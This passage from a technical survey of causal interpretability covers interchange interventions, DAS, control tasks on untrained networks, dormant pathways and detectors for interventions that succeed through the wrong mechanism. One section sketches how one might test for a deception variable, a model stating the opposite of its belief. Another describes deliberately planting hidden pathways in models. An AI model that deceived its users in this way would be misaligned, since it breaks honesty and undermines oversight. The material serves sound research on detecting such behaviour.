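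The wrong answers after failed swaps could help decide between these explanations. If Gemma often named someone one or two places from the predicted position, the state would probably hold an imprecise position. If it named the person from the source prompt, the state would probably hold the answer itself.

### August plus six

People usually think of months as a cycle, in which January follows December. Some language models also arrange months in a circle in their hidden states. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama-3.1-8B mostly answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving six steps around such a circle.

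The study used DAS to look for three variables at the last token of the prompt: the starting month, the number of months to add and the resulting month. Just before the second half of layer 18, swaps of the starting month or the number to add succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the resulting month reached 100%. The researchers found the same sequence for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

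These swaps show where the model combines its two inputs, but not whether the result is "February" or 14. Both lead to the answer "February" in any question about months, so the perfect score for "resulting month" is equally good evidence for "sum".

To separate the two, the researchers copied the state between different tasks. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". Copying the state in layer 18 worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, it worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without intervention.

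Copying in the opposite direction is more informative. When the state from "six months after August" was copied into an addition prompt, the answer tended to be 14. Questions with the same month as their answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers after copying. A state that held only "March" couldn't have produced this difference.

Llama gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of these tests, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, as correct. The intervention never made a month more likely as the answer to the addition prompt.

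The same method helps explain why Llama often fails on questions like "What month is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30. When Llama answered incorrectly, copying the state into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, the model added correctly and went wrong when it converted the sum to a month.

The study also found that Llama represents the sum as a place on each of several circles, which have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places. On the circle with ten places, 14 is in the same place as 4, but the circles with more places distinguish the two. The researchers located these circles with probes trained only on addition. When they moved the model's internal state to the places for a different sum, its answers about months, weekdays and hours changed accordingly. They had to make the change ten times as strong as the natural values, so the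 circles may be only part of what the later layers use.

The circle of twelve months does exist in Llama. Probes found it at the starting month's token in every part of the network, but couldn't reliably find it at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The model doesn't calculate by moving around this circle, although the circle's presence and the correct answers could easily suggest that it does.

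These results don't show that Llama lacks the human concept of a month, since many people would also solve the problem by adding 8 and 6 and subtracting 12. But anyone who labeled the state in layer 18 "February" would predict the wrong result when that state was patched into an addition prompt.

### Scores across tasks

MIB allows a broader comparison because it fixes the tasks, the high-level models and the input pairs. Its variables include city attributes, the position and letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and the carry in two-digit addition.

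In the multiple-choice pairs, copying the position of the correct answer from the source to the base should have a different effect from copying its letter. Suppose the base question has options labeled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, so the answer is "C". The source question has options labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Copying the position should change the base's answer to "A", the label of its fourth option, while copying the letter should change it to "D".

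The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B at each method's best layer. The last column gives the better of two newer approaches where both have a score. The first, from *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, takes the expected answers from the language model itself instead of running a high-level model. The second adds non-linear functions to DAS. One team used it in the competition that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes.

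| Variable | Whole-state patching | DAS | Newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the right option, questions about colors | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position of the right option, questions about colors | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| Letter of the right option, science questions | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Position of the right option, science questions | 72% | 84% | 92% |
| Carry in addition | 45% | 65% | 65% |
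| Continent of a city | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Country of a city | 53% | 64% | 79% |
| Language of a city | 57% | 70% | 79% |

Random directions scored about 30% on the multiple-choice variables and 26% on the carry, and DAS outperformed them in every case where this comparison is available. The perfect scores for the letter are still unremarkable, because late in the network the state at the last token largely determines the next word, so copying the whole state copies the answer.

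The scores for position are better evidence, because whole-state patching does much worse there. *PLOT* reports that in one run on Gemma-2-2B, DAS worked best in layer 17 for position and in layer 20 for the letter, the order that the high-level model requires. Across five runs, DAS averaged 92% for position and 87% for the letter, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Most scores in the table come from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

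Changing the option labels tests whether the position variable represents an option's position rather than its label. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* froze subspaces trained on Gemma with the original labels, then relabeled the options. With lowercase letters in both prompts, every swap succeeded. When only the source used digits, 92–96% succeeded, so the copied state doesn't depend much on the source's labels. When the base used digits, success fell to 45–49%, even though Gemma answered 95% of the digit-labeled questions correctly. Gemma apparently has another way to choose the answer when the options are labeled with digits.

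The gains on city attributes call for more caution because, as Arad and colleagues warn, a non-linear map may learn to compute the variable itself. Sutter and colleagues' theorem describes the extreme form of this problem. The simpler of Arad and colleagues' two maps did about as well as the more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring, but neither score shows how much of the improvement comes from structure that Llama actually uses.

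### Why the carry is hard to find

The carry has the weakest result in the table, although it is probably the variable most people would expect to find. In 17 + 25, adding 7 and 5 produces a carry, and the sum is 42. If the intervention replaces this carry with the value from 30 + 47, which doesn't produce one, the answer should change to 32.

Mueller and colleagues suggest that these language models may have no carry variable or may store it non-linearly. The circles in *Arithmetic in the Wild* make the first explanation plausible. On a circle with 100 places, moving 25 places forward from 17 leads to 42. A network that adds this way doesn't need to compute separately whether the ones digits produce a carry, though it could still do so for another purpose. Adding this way would also explain why Llama's accuracy hardly changed when Sutter and colleagues deleted the directions they had aligned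 with the carry.

Some of the failures may come from the scoring. Gemma-2-2B's answer to an addition problem takes several tokens, and after a swap the model can produce a number that is neither the sum with the carry nor the sum without it. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports a score in one layer of 46% when Gemma could give any answer, and 71% when the score depended only on which of the two sums Gemma gave a higher probability. The swap had often moved Gemma toward the predicted sum, even when its full answer was wrong.

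Rival variables can also coexist, as the benchmark's test of indirect object identification, the task with Ann and Tom, shows. MIB's high-level model includes both the position and the identity of the repeated name, because earlier interventions on GPT-2 small found that both contribute. The score is the squared error in predicting how strongly GPT-2 prefers one name to the other, so lower is better. DAS had errors of 2.20 for position and 2.08 for identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 when researchers swapped whole components. Directions within those components therefore separate the two variables modestly better than whole components do.

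### The right answer or the model's answer?

MIB leaves out questions that the language model answers incorrectly, so on the remaining questions the right option is always the one the model chooses. A state that scores well as "position of the right option" could equally be "position of the option the model will choose".

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* distinguishes the correct answer from the model's own answer by including questions the model gets wrong. It trained subspaces in Gemma-2-2B on 2,241 science questions, of which Gemma answered about 80% correctly. After a swap, the expected answer came from the answer key for one subspace and from Gemma's own probabilities over the four options for another.

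They then copied each subspace between held-out questions. In 111 of the 589 pairs, Gemma had answered the source question incorrectly. In those pairs, the subspace trained on Gemma's probabilities transferred Gemma's wrong choice 86% of the time, and even the subspace trained on the answer key transferred it 72% of the time. The state therefore mostly carries the option Gemma favors, whether or not that option is correct.

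The subspace trained on the answer key scored slightly higher on MIB's usual measure, which excludes Gemma's mistakes, at 71.5% compared with 70.0% for the other subspace. But it was worse at transferring Gemma's choice when Gemma was wrong.

### From answers to truth and deception

The same ambiguity would matter much more in a test for truth or belief. An internal state could track whether a statement is true, whether the model treats it as true, or whether the model is about to affirm it. All three agree when an honest model answers correctly. Truth and belief differ when the model is mistaken, and belief and the coming answer differ when a prompt asks the model to say something it treats as false. A test without either kind of input can't show which of the three the state tracks.

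MIB's variables concern positions, letters, names, carries and facts about cities, not truth, belief or deception. The other experiments above test price limits, places in a list and calendar arithmetic. These concepts suit interchange interventions because researchers can easily state what each swap should do. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* acknowledges that it may be hard even to list suitable answers for more abstract variables.

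A simple high-level model of deception would have two variables: what the language model believes and whether it intends to mislead. If it intends to mislead, it states the opposite of its belief. Copying the state thought to represent this intention from a deceptive run into an honest one should therefore turn "yes" into "no". But a state that just reverses the answer, or one that marks the prompt as a game or fiction, would have the same effect.

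The isolation requirement suggests testing whether, after the swap, the model still acts on its original belief where the listener can't see, for example when it chooses a tool or takes notes for its own later use. The inputs should also include honest mistakes, open role-play and false statements that the user asked for. If the supposed deception variable has the same value in those cases as in real attempts to mislead, its label is wrong, even if the swaps reliably reverse the answer.

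## Control experiments on untrained networks

A network's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) depends partly on what the network computes and partly on what the search for an alignment map can achieve by itself. To separate the two, researchers can run the same search on a network that can't do the task, usually an untrained one with random weights. If the untrained network passes the test for a variable such as "the first two inputs are the same", passing doesn't show that a trained network has that variable.

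*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it did not correct for the many comparisons it made. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for an untrained copy of BERT. A simple probe could predict from the model's hidden states, better than chance, whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative.

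The paper calls the comparison with an untrained network a low bar. An untrained network has learned neither "same" nor "distance", so a trained network that clearly outscores it could have learned either one.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also made up a control task in which each word has a random label that it keeps in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

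A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any labeling of the words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed the accuracy on parts of speech.

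Considering selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

### Control tasks for interventions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, applied this idea to interventions on 29 grammatical tasks, using the Pythia models, which are language models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. In one task, a sentence about a man should continue with "he" and a sentence about a woman with "she". They replaced one sentence's value along a single direction of the hidden state with the value from the other sentence, the source, and measured how far the model's preference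 moved toward the source's pronoun. Their measure, a log odds-ratio, is 0 if the replacement has no effect.

In the control version, the swap should promote "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". Neither word has an obvious connection to a person's gender. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one keeps the inputs in the same two groups and changes only the outputs, so it measures how easily a method can connect a real distinction in the input to an arbitrary effect on the output.

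The table compares directions found by DAS with directions taken from linear probes, averaged over all the tasks.

| Size of Pythia model | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 410 million weights | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion weights | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had by far the largest effects, but the probe directions were more selective in models with at least 160 million weights. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its training, since it was the only method they tested that learned from the model's outputs. DAS also found effects in a Pythia model with random weights.

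The gap between DAS's effect and its selectivity grows from about 2 in the smallest model to more than 7 in the largest, so DAS apparently has more opportunities to make false connections in larger trained models. This would make sense if training creates both directions that separate the inputs and directions that control the outputs, the two ingredients of the parasite features described earlier. Sutter and colleagues tested their example of gender controlling a verb's number on a trained Pythia model with a billion weights. Rotations had some effect, and a slightly more flexible linear map had a strong one. A trained network with a nonsensical task can therefore be a more demanding control than an untrained network.

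### Three kinds of map

In the experiments that accompany their theorem about unrestricted maps, Sutter and colleagues varied both the network's training and the flexibility of the map. They compared three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is. The search can only choose which whole units to swap, adding them one at a time.
- The linear map is the rotation that DAS normally learns.
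- The non-linear map is a reversible network. Each of its layers splits the state into two halves, a and b. It replaces a with a + F(b), and then replaces b with b + G(a), using the new a. F and G are small neural networks.

Interventions require a map that researchers can run backward, because they have to turn the swapped values back into a hidden state. In a reversible network, subtracting G(a) and then F(b) recovers the original halves exactly, however complicated F and G are. Researchers can therefore make the map more flexible by adding layers or widening F and G.

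### The equality task without training

The equality network was the same size as in the original DAS experiment and, after training, answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. With linear maps, IIA for the two-relation model fell sharply in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The drop under linear maps had suggested where the network combines the two relations, but the drop disappeared once the map could undo the combination.

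The researchers then applied the maps to the first layer of networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% in the best of five runs, where guessing would score about 50%. As training progressed, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

A related task showed how the choice of map can affect which concept researchers report. Its inputs are three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair and at least one outer pair match. Two high-level models always give the same answer as each other but store different intermediate values. One stores whether the middle pair matches and whether either outer pair does. The other stores whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both do.

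Linear maps fitted the first model better than the second, especially in later layers, where the second scored close to 50%. The ten-layer reversible network fitted both almost perfectly. A single-layer reversible network fitted the second model almost perfectly, but it never fitted the first perfectly in layer 2, however wide the researchers made it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network may store the second model's variables linearly at first and non-linearly later, which would mean that the linear maps fitted the wrong model better.

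The flexible maps didn't always succeed. In the trained equality network, the high-level model that stores only the first object stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same hidden state, so the failure probably wasn't because the network had discarded the object's identity. But the network had pushed some states very close together. In the third layer, the closest states that agreed on both relations were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for the closest states that didn't.

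The map probably lacked the capacity to separate such similar states. When it was trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored above 99% on them, but with the full training set it couldn't exceed 55% even on the training data. A low score from a flexible map may therefore mean that the map is too small rather than that the variable is absent.

### Language models that can't do the task

For indirect object identification, Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. The high-level model had one variable, the position of the repeated name. They swapped half of the transformed state's dimensions in a middle layer.

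Only the two larger models learned the task, but models of all four sizes reached perfect alignment under the non-linear map when their weights were random. The fully trained 31M and 70M models scored lower than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the hidden states of these small models become concentrated in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

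These results are possible because an untrained transformer still carries information about its input, which a flexible map can use to compute which name is repeated. The only possible answers are the two names in the sentence, so the map then just has to find a state from which the network happens to score the correct name higher.

The network doesn't have to score the right name higher on ordinary runs, because the theorem requires correct answers only for swaps between identical inputs, which are rare or absent in a normal test.

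The training record of one map also suggests that the result came from the map rather than the language model. For the untrained 31M model, the map's loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. The language model's weights were frozen, so all the improvement came from changes to the map. The map generalized to new sentences, but not to sentences with unfamiliar names.

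In the 410M model, the amount of flexibility needed for a high score fell during training:

| Map | IIA during the training of Pythia 410M |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer reversible network | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| Four-layer reversible network | Nearly perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| One- or two-layer reversible network | Perfect only later in training |
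| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The model began to learn the task around step 3,000. The dip at step 1,000 may have occurred because the model was mostly predicting common words and ignoring context. A swap is less likely to control the answer when the hidden state has little influence on the output.

The researchers also tested five versions of the 410M model trained from different random starting points. The non-linear map usually aligned perfectly with them both before and after full training. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but the search found no good alignment, probably because the researchers hadn't tuned the map's training enough.

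### Why trust the linear result?

The linear scores are more believable because they rose as the 410M model learned the task. Since the same kind of map did worse on the untrained model, training must have changed something that the map relies on. Training could have produced the variable in the high-level model, or it could have produced directions that a linear map can combine into a parasite feature. Either change could make the scores rise as the model learns, so the rise doesn't establish that the model has the variable.

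Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues take this as a sign that the map itself may have learned part of the task. A less worrying possibility is that a swap corrects some of the model's own mistakes, as with Alpaca. Running the search again with arbitrary answer words, as in CausalGym, would help distinguish these explanations. If the map could control those words equally well, its high score would be weak evidence about how the model does the real task.

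Sutter and colleagues say their results might lead one to believe that the model stores the variable linearly, but that they cannot formally justify this intuition.

### Limiting the map

The most common solution is to allow only linear maps from the start, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* does. This prevents researchers from adding flexibility until a favorite high-level model passes, but they still need a reason to expect the network to represent the variable linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that neuroscientists who compare brain activity with computer models disagree about the same issue, with some considering arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others unnecessarily restrictive.

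Whether a variable looks linear can also depend on how researchers describe it. A network trained on the board game Othello seemed to store the board non-linearly when researchers looked for black and white pieces. Others later found a linear representation by looking for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. If a linear map fails, the researcher may therefore have chosen the wrong concept, which is easy to miss if a more flexible map then succeeds.

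Researchers can instead report IIA for a range of maps, from the simplest to the most complex. For the 410M model, this shows a difference between the trained and untrained versions that is not visible with the eight-layer map alone. However, it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and complexity into one measure for probes. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, so a more complex probe scores better only if its accuracy saves more bits than its complexity adds. A similar measure for interventions could count the bits needed to send the high-level model's answers after swaps, but the total would depend on how researchers chose to encode the map.

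Subtracting a control score gives a single number without measuring complexity, but the number depends on the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A probe can therefore score well by memorizing each word's label, so a high control score might mean only that the control was easy.

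A control is more useful if it targets a particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching in earlier states succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, so they had detected something besides position.

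Subtracting a control score also fails when the map is too flexible. With the eight-layer map, the trained and untrained 410M models both score close to 100%, so the difference is about zero, as it would be whether or not the trained model had the variable. Researchers who subtract a control score therefore still have to limit the map first, so that a network without the variable can score low.

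## Control experiments on the intervention itself

Even in a trained network, a successful swap may not show how the network normally works, because the patched hidden state may be one that no input produces. Later layers may respond to this state in a way they never respond to ordinary ones. The output may then change as the high-level model predicts, even though the network does not use the swapped part on normal runs.

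### An effect from two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers swap a single direction. The swap can change the output only if the base and source have different values along the direction and later layers respond to it. A direction v can get these two properties from two unrelated parts:

v = (p + q)/√2,

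where p and q have length one and stand at right angles. The hidden state varies along p from one input to the next, but later layers ignore p. Later layers would respond to a change along q, but the state has the same value along q on every tested input. A route like q is a dormant pathway, because it can change the output but doesn't vary on normal runs.

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Swapping along v adds (v·Δ)v to the base state. Since Δ has no component along q, this equals

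½(p·Δ)p + ½(p·Δ)q.

Later layers respond to the q term but not the p term, so swapping along p alone would do nothing. Swapping along q alone would also do nothing, because base and source have the same value along q. Swapping along the combination of p and q changes the state along q because base and source differ along p.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3, so h3 alone determines the output on ordinary runs. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h3 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. Both directions would have an IIA of 100% on any set of inputs, but the combined direction changes the output only through h2, which is 0 on every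 ordinary run.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for dormant pathways in a real language model, GPT-2 small, using pairs of sentences from the indirect object task that differ only in the order of the two names. Earlier research had found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, pass on the position of the repeated name. Heads in layers 7 and 8 add this information to the residual stream, the running state at each token that every layer adds its output to, and heads in later layers use it to pick a name.

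Layer 8 also contains an MLP, which processes each token separately and had seemed to contribute little to this task. It expands the state to 3,072 numbers, then multiplies them by a matrix that reduces them to 768. The matrix maps at least 2,304 independent directions to zero, so there are many candidates for p.

The researchers ran DAS on the MLP layer and on the residual stream just after it. They measured how much each swap reduced GPT-2's log odds for the right name over the other name. A reduction of 100% means that on average neither name is more likely than the other.

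| What the swap copies | MLP layer, reduction | MLP layer, answers changed | Residual stream, reduction | Residual stream, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0% | 124% | 55% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 4% | 141% | 75% |
| Only the part of the direction that later layers read | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0.4% |

Copying the whole MLP state slightly strengthened GPT-2's preference for the right name, but swapping one learned direction removed almost half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. The test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers randomized the MLP layer's weights, so the effect doesn't depend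 on anything the layer has learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. Whenever one part of a network passes a variable to a later part through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them receives a state that varies with that variable, and the layer's output can reach the direction that the later part reads. These two conditions are enough to supply both p and q.

Their successful example was in the residual stream. Every direction there is read by some later component, so they considered only what the three most important name-picking heads read. Removing the part of the learned direction that these heads don't read reduced its effect only slightly. The learned direction also resembled the one to which those heads are most sensitive (a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions), and they found that the earlier heads write to it. This evidence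 supports the claim that, in normal runs, earlier heads put the position of the repeated name into the residual stream and later heads use it. For the MLP layer, the evidence shows only that a swap there can influence the answer.

### What the reply disputes

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, object to calling these effects illusions. They argue that the test of removing the ignored part also rejects directions that everyone accepts. In the copying network, the output depends only on the hidden state's component along (0, 2, 1). The h3 direction's component along that line is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with only this component raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so even h3 loses 80% of its effect.

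The calculation depends on the length of the piece. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales each piece to length one, and say that this would make the loss even larger. In this example, rescaling removes the loss completely, and a swap along (0, 2, 1)/√5 gives an output of 5. The test still fails here because the combined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same rescaled piece and also keeps its full effect. A network with one output reads only one direction, so the test can't distinguish the two. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer's matrix reads up to 768 directions.

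Even the claim that h3 is the real route depends on how we describe the hidden state. Instead of the three units, we could use the three perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The hidden state then varies with the input along the first and second directions, and the output depends on the first and third. In this description the first direction, the "illusory" one, carries the number, while the second doesn't affect the output and the third is dormant. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the equivalent redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP layer with the residual stream, and that a network's components do different enough work to make this a poor explanation.

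The groups also disagree about how large an effect has to be. The learned direction in the MLP layer changed only 4% of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that reducing the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would cut the log odds by about half, although the model would still choose the same name. Makelov and colleagues prefer log odds because several components often contribute to one signal, and three effects of this size together would usually change the answer.

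They also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed a recalled fact, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger here, because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts and only had to produce one particular answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether DAS goes wrong when researchers train it on many pairs and test it on others.

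On the indirect object task, the two groups largely agree about where the variable is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The groups still disagree about how to describe an effect that appears only under intervention. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP layer could contain two real signals that cancel each other out, but think it unlikely that this happens in every layer where such a direction exists. Either way, the MLP layer as a whole doesn't help GPT-2 choose the right name on ordinary runs.

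Another response is to avoid searching for the subspace with the largest effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the hidden state into subspaces that share as little information as possible. This should rule out the direction (p + q)/√2, because the variation along p would be split between that direction and the rest of the state. The paper also patches only the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

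### Harmless and harmful unnatural states

Checking whether a swap produces a natural state is not enough. Ordinary states of the copying network have the form (x, 0, x), so swapping h3, which gives (1, 0, 5), also produces a state that no input would.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls such departures divergence and distinguishes harmless from pernicious cases. The state (1, 0, 5) is harmless for a claim about how the network computes its output, because it differs from the natural state (5, 0, 5) only in h1, which no later part of the network uses. Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention. The state (3, 2, 1) does this by activating h2.

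Some divergence is almost unavoidable. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from (1, 0) and the vertical one from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that swapping coordinates between enough pairs always produces a state outside the natural region unless the region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured divergence in language models after several kinds of intervention, including DAS on the price-range task described earlier.

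Their example of a hidden pathway is a small network that outputs "A" when the sum of three ReLU units is above zero. The intervention adds the average difference between A and B states to a B state. For one of the two B states, this raises the sum to 0.5 and the network outputs "A", but the increase comes entirely from a unit that is 0 on every natural input. For the other B state, the output changes through a unit that some natural A inputs also activate. A high success rate can therefore include changes through units that are never active on natural inputs.

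A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until something else in the input changes. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a variable for context and a third answer, "C". In some contexts the patched network gives the expected answer, "A", but in others it gives "C", even though the context alone would not cause that answer. Since no one can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting divergence and testing swaps in several contexts.

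Whether divergence matters depends on the claim. A swap that works through a hidden pathway still shows that researchers can make the network answer "A", but not that the network normally uses the swapped state to recognize A. To reduce the risk, Grant and colleagues added a term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the intended variable values. On the price task, this reduced divergence without lowering IIA. They stress that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways, and they don't have a general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

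### Planting a wrong mechanism

It is hard to evaluate a detector for swaps that succeed for the wrong reason, because nobody knows which swaps those are in an ordinary network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solves this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway has a threshold just above the highest value that any prompt in the dataset produces, so it stays inactive on ordinary runs, but an intervention can activate it.

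The tasks were choosing between singular and plural verbs and between "he" and "she". For each of about 1.4 million interventions, the researchers compared the answer given with the planted pathways switched on to the answer given with them off. If a successful intervention gave the opposite answer with the pathways off, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

Their detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, doesn't need to know where the pathways are:

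1. For each answer, record the normal range of every later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts that lead to that answer.
2. Repeat the intervention while keeping each neuron within the range for the answer it produced.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, relative to its typical preference on ordinary prompts.

A variant first moves the later states toward similar natural states, which can also remove unusual combinations of normal values. The table shows how well each method separates wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that the method ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. The ranges cover all four models and both tasks.

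| Detector | Pathway pushes neurons outside their normal ranges | Every neuron stays within its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting each neuron to its normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving toward similar natural states, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was often worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from wrong-mechanism ones. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states, probably because a planted pathway lets a small change in the state change the answer. A natural-looking patched state is therefore poor evidence that the swap worked in the normal way.

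The new detector's best scores overstate its performance because they come from pathways with exactly the symptom it is built to detect. With a cutoff of one typical preference, it detected 80–94% of those interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, but at most 2.6% of the ones in which every neuron stayed within its range. The test for false alarms used a small artificial network. At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful cases, the detector flagged no harmless divergence of the kind that later layers ignore, while distance measures flagged at least 93% of it.

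Liu and Chen also found that DAS readily uses hidden pathways. On the pronoun task, when pathways pushed neurons outside their normal ranges, 81–100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those pathways. On the verb task, the share varied from less than 1% to 76%. These results show that training DAS on the right answers gives it no reason to prefer the model's usual mechanism. They don't show how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models, because the researchers designed the pathways to be easy to activate.

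In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share of successes on the pronoun task that depended on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the researchers stopped DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions exceeded the detector's cutoff. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B when DAS was prevented from using its usual direction and the direction of greatest variation. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. These 49 are only candidates for a wrong mechanism, because the right one is unknown.

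If this detector finds no abnormal neurons, the swap probably doesn't depend on single MLP neurons behaving abnormally at the last token. It could still depend on unusual combinations of neurons, abnormal behavior at other tokens, or changes in attention.

### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use a control that needs no detector or planted pathway. They compare the effect of patching a learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same place. Patching the whole state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network. The learned direction is only part of that state, yet patching it often has a larger effect.

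Here, a patch's effect is the change it causes in the log odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. The unit, T, is the change from switching the entire input. Patching the whole of the last state before the output has an effect of exactly T, because the rest of the computation depends only on that state. Patching a single location earlier in the network usually has a smaller effect, because information also reaches the output through other locations.

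Let Δ again be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the direction that increases the log odds fastest. For small changes, copying the whole state changes the log odds by w·Δ. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the same total. Copying one part can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole state only if the remaining parts together lower the log odds.

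For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so whole-state patching has an effect of 1. A learned direction halfway between them splits Δ as follows.

| Part of the change | Movement of the state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Along the learned direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The rest | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |

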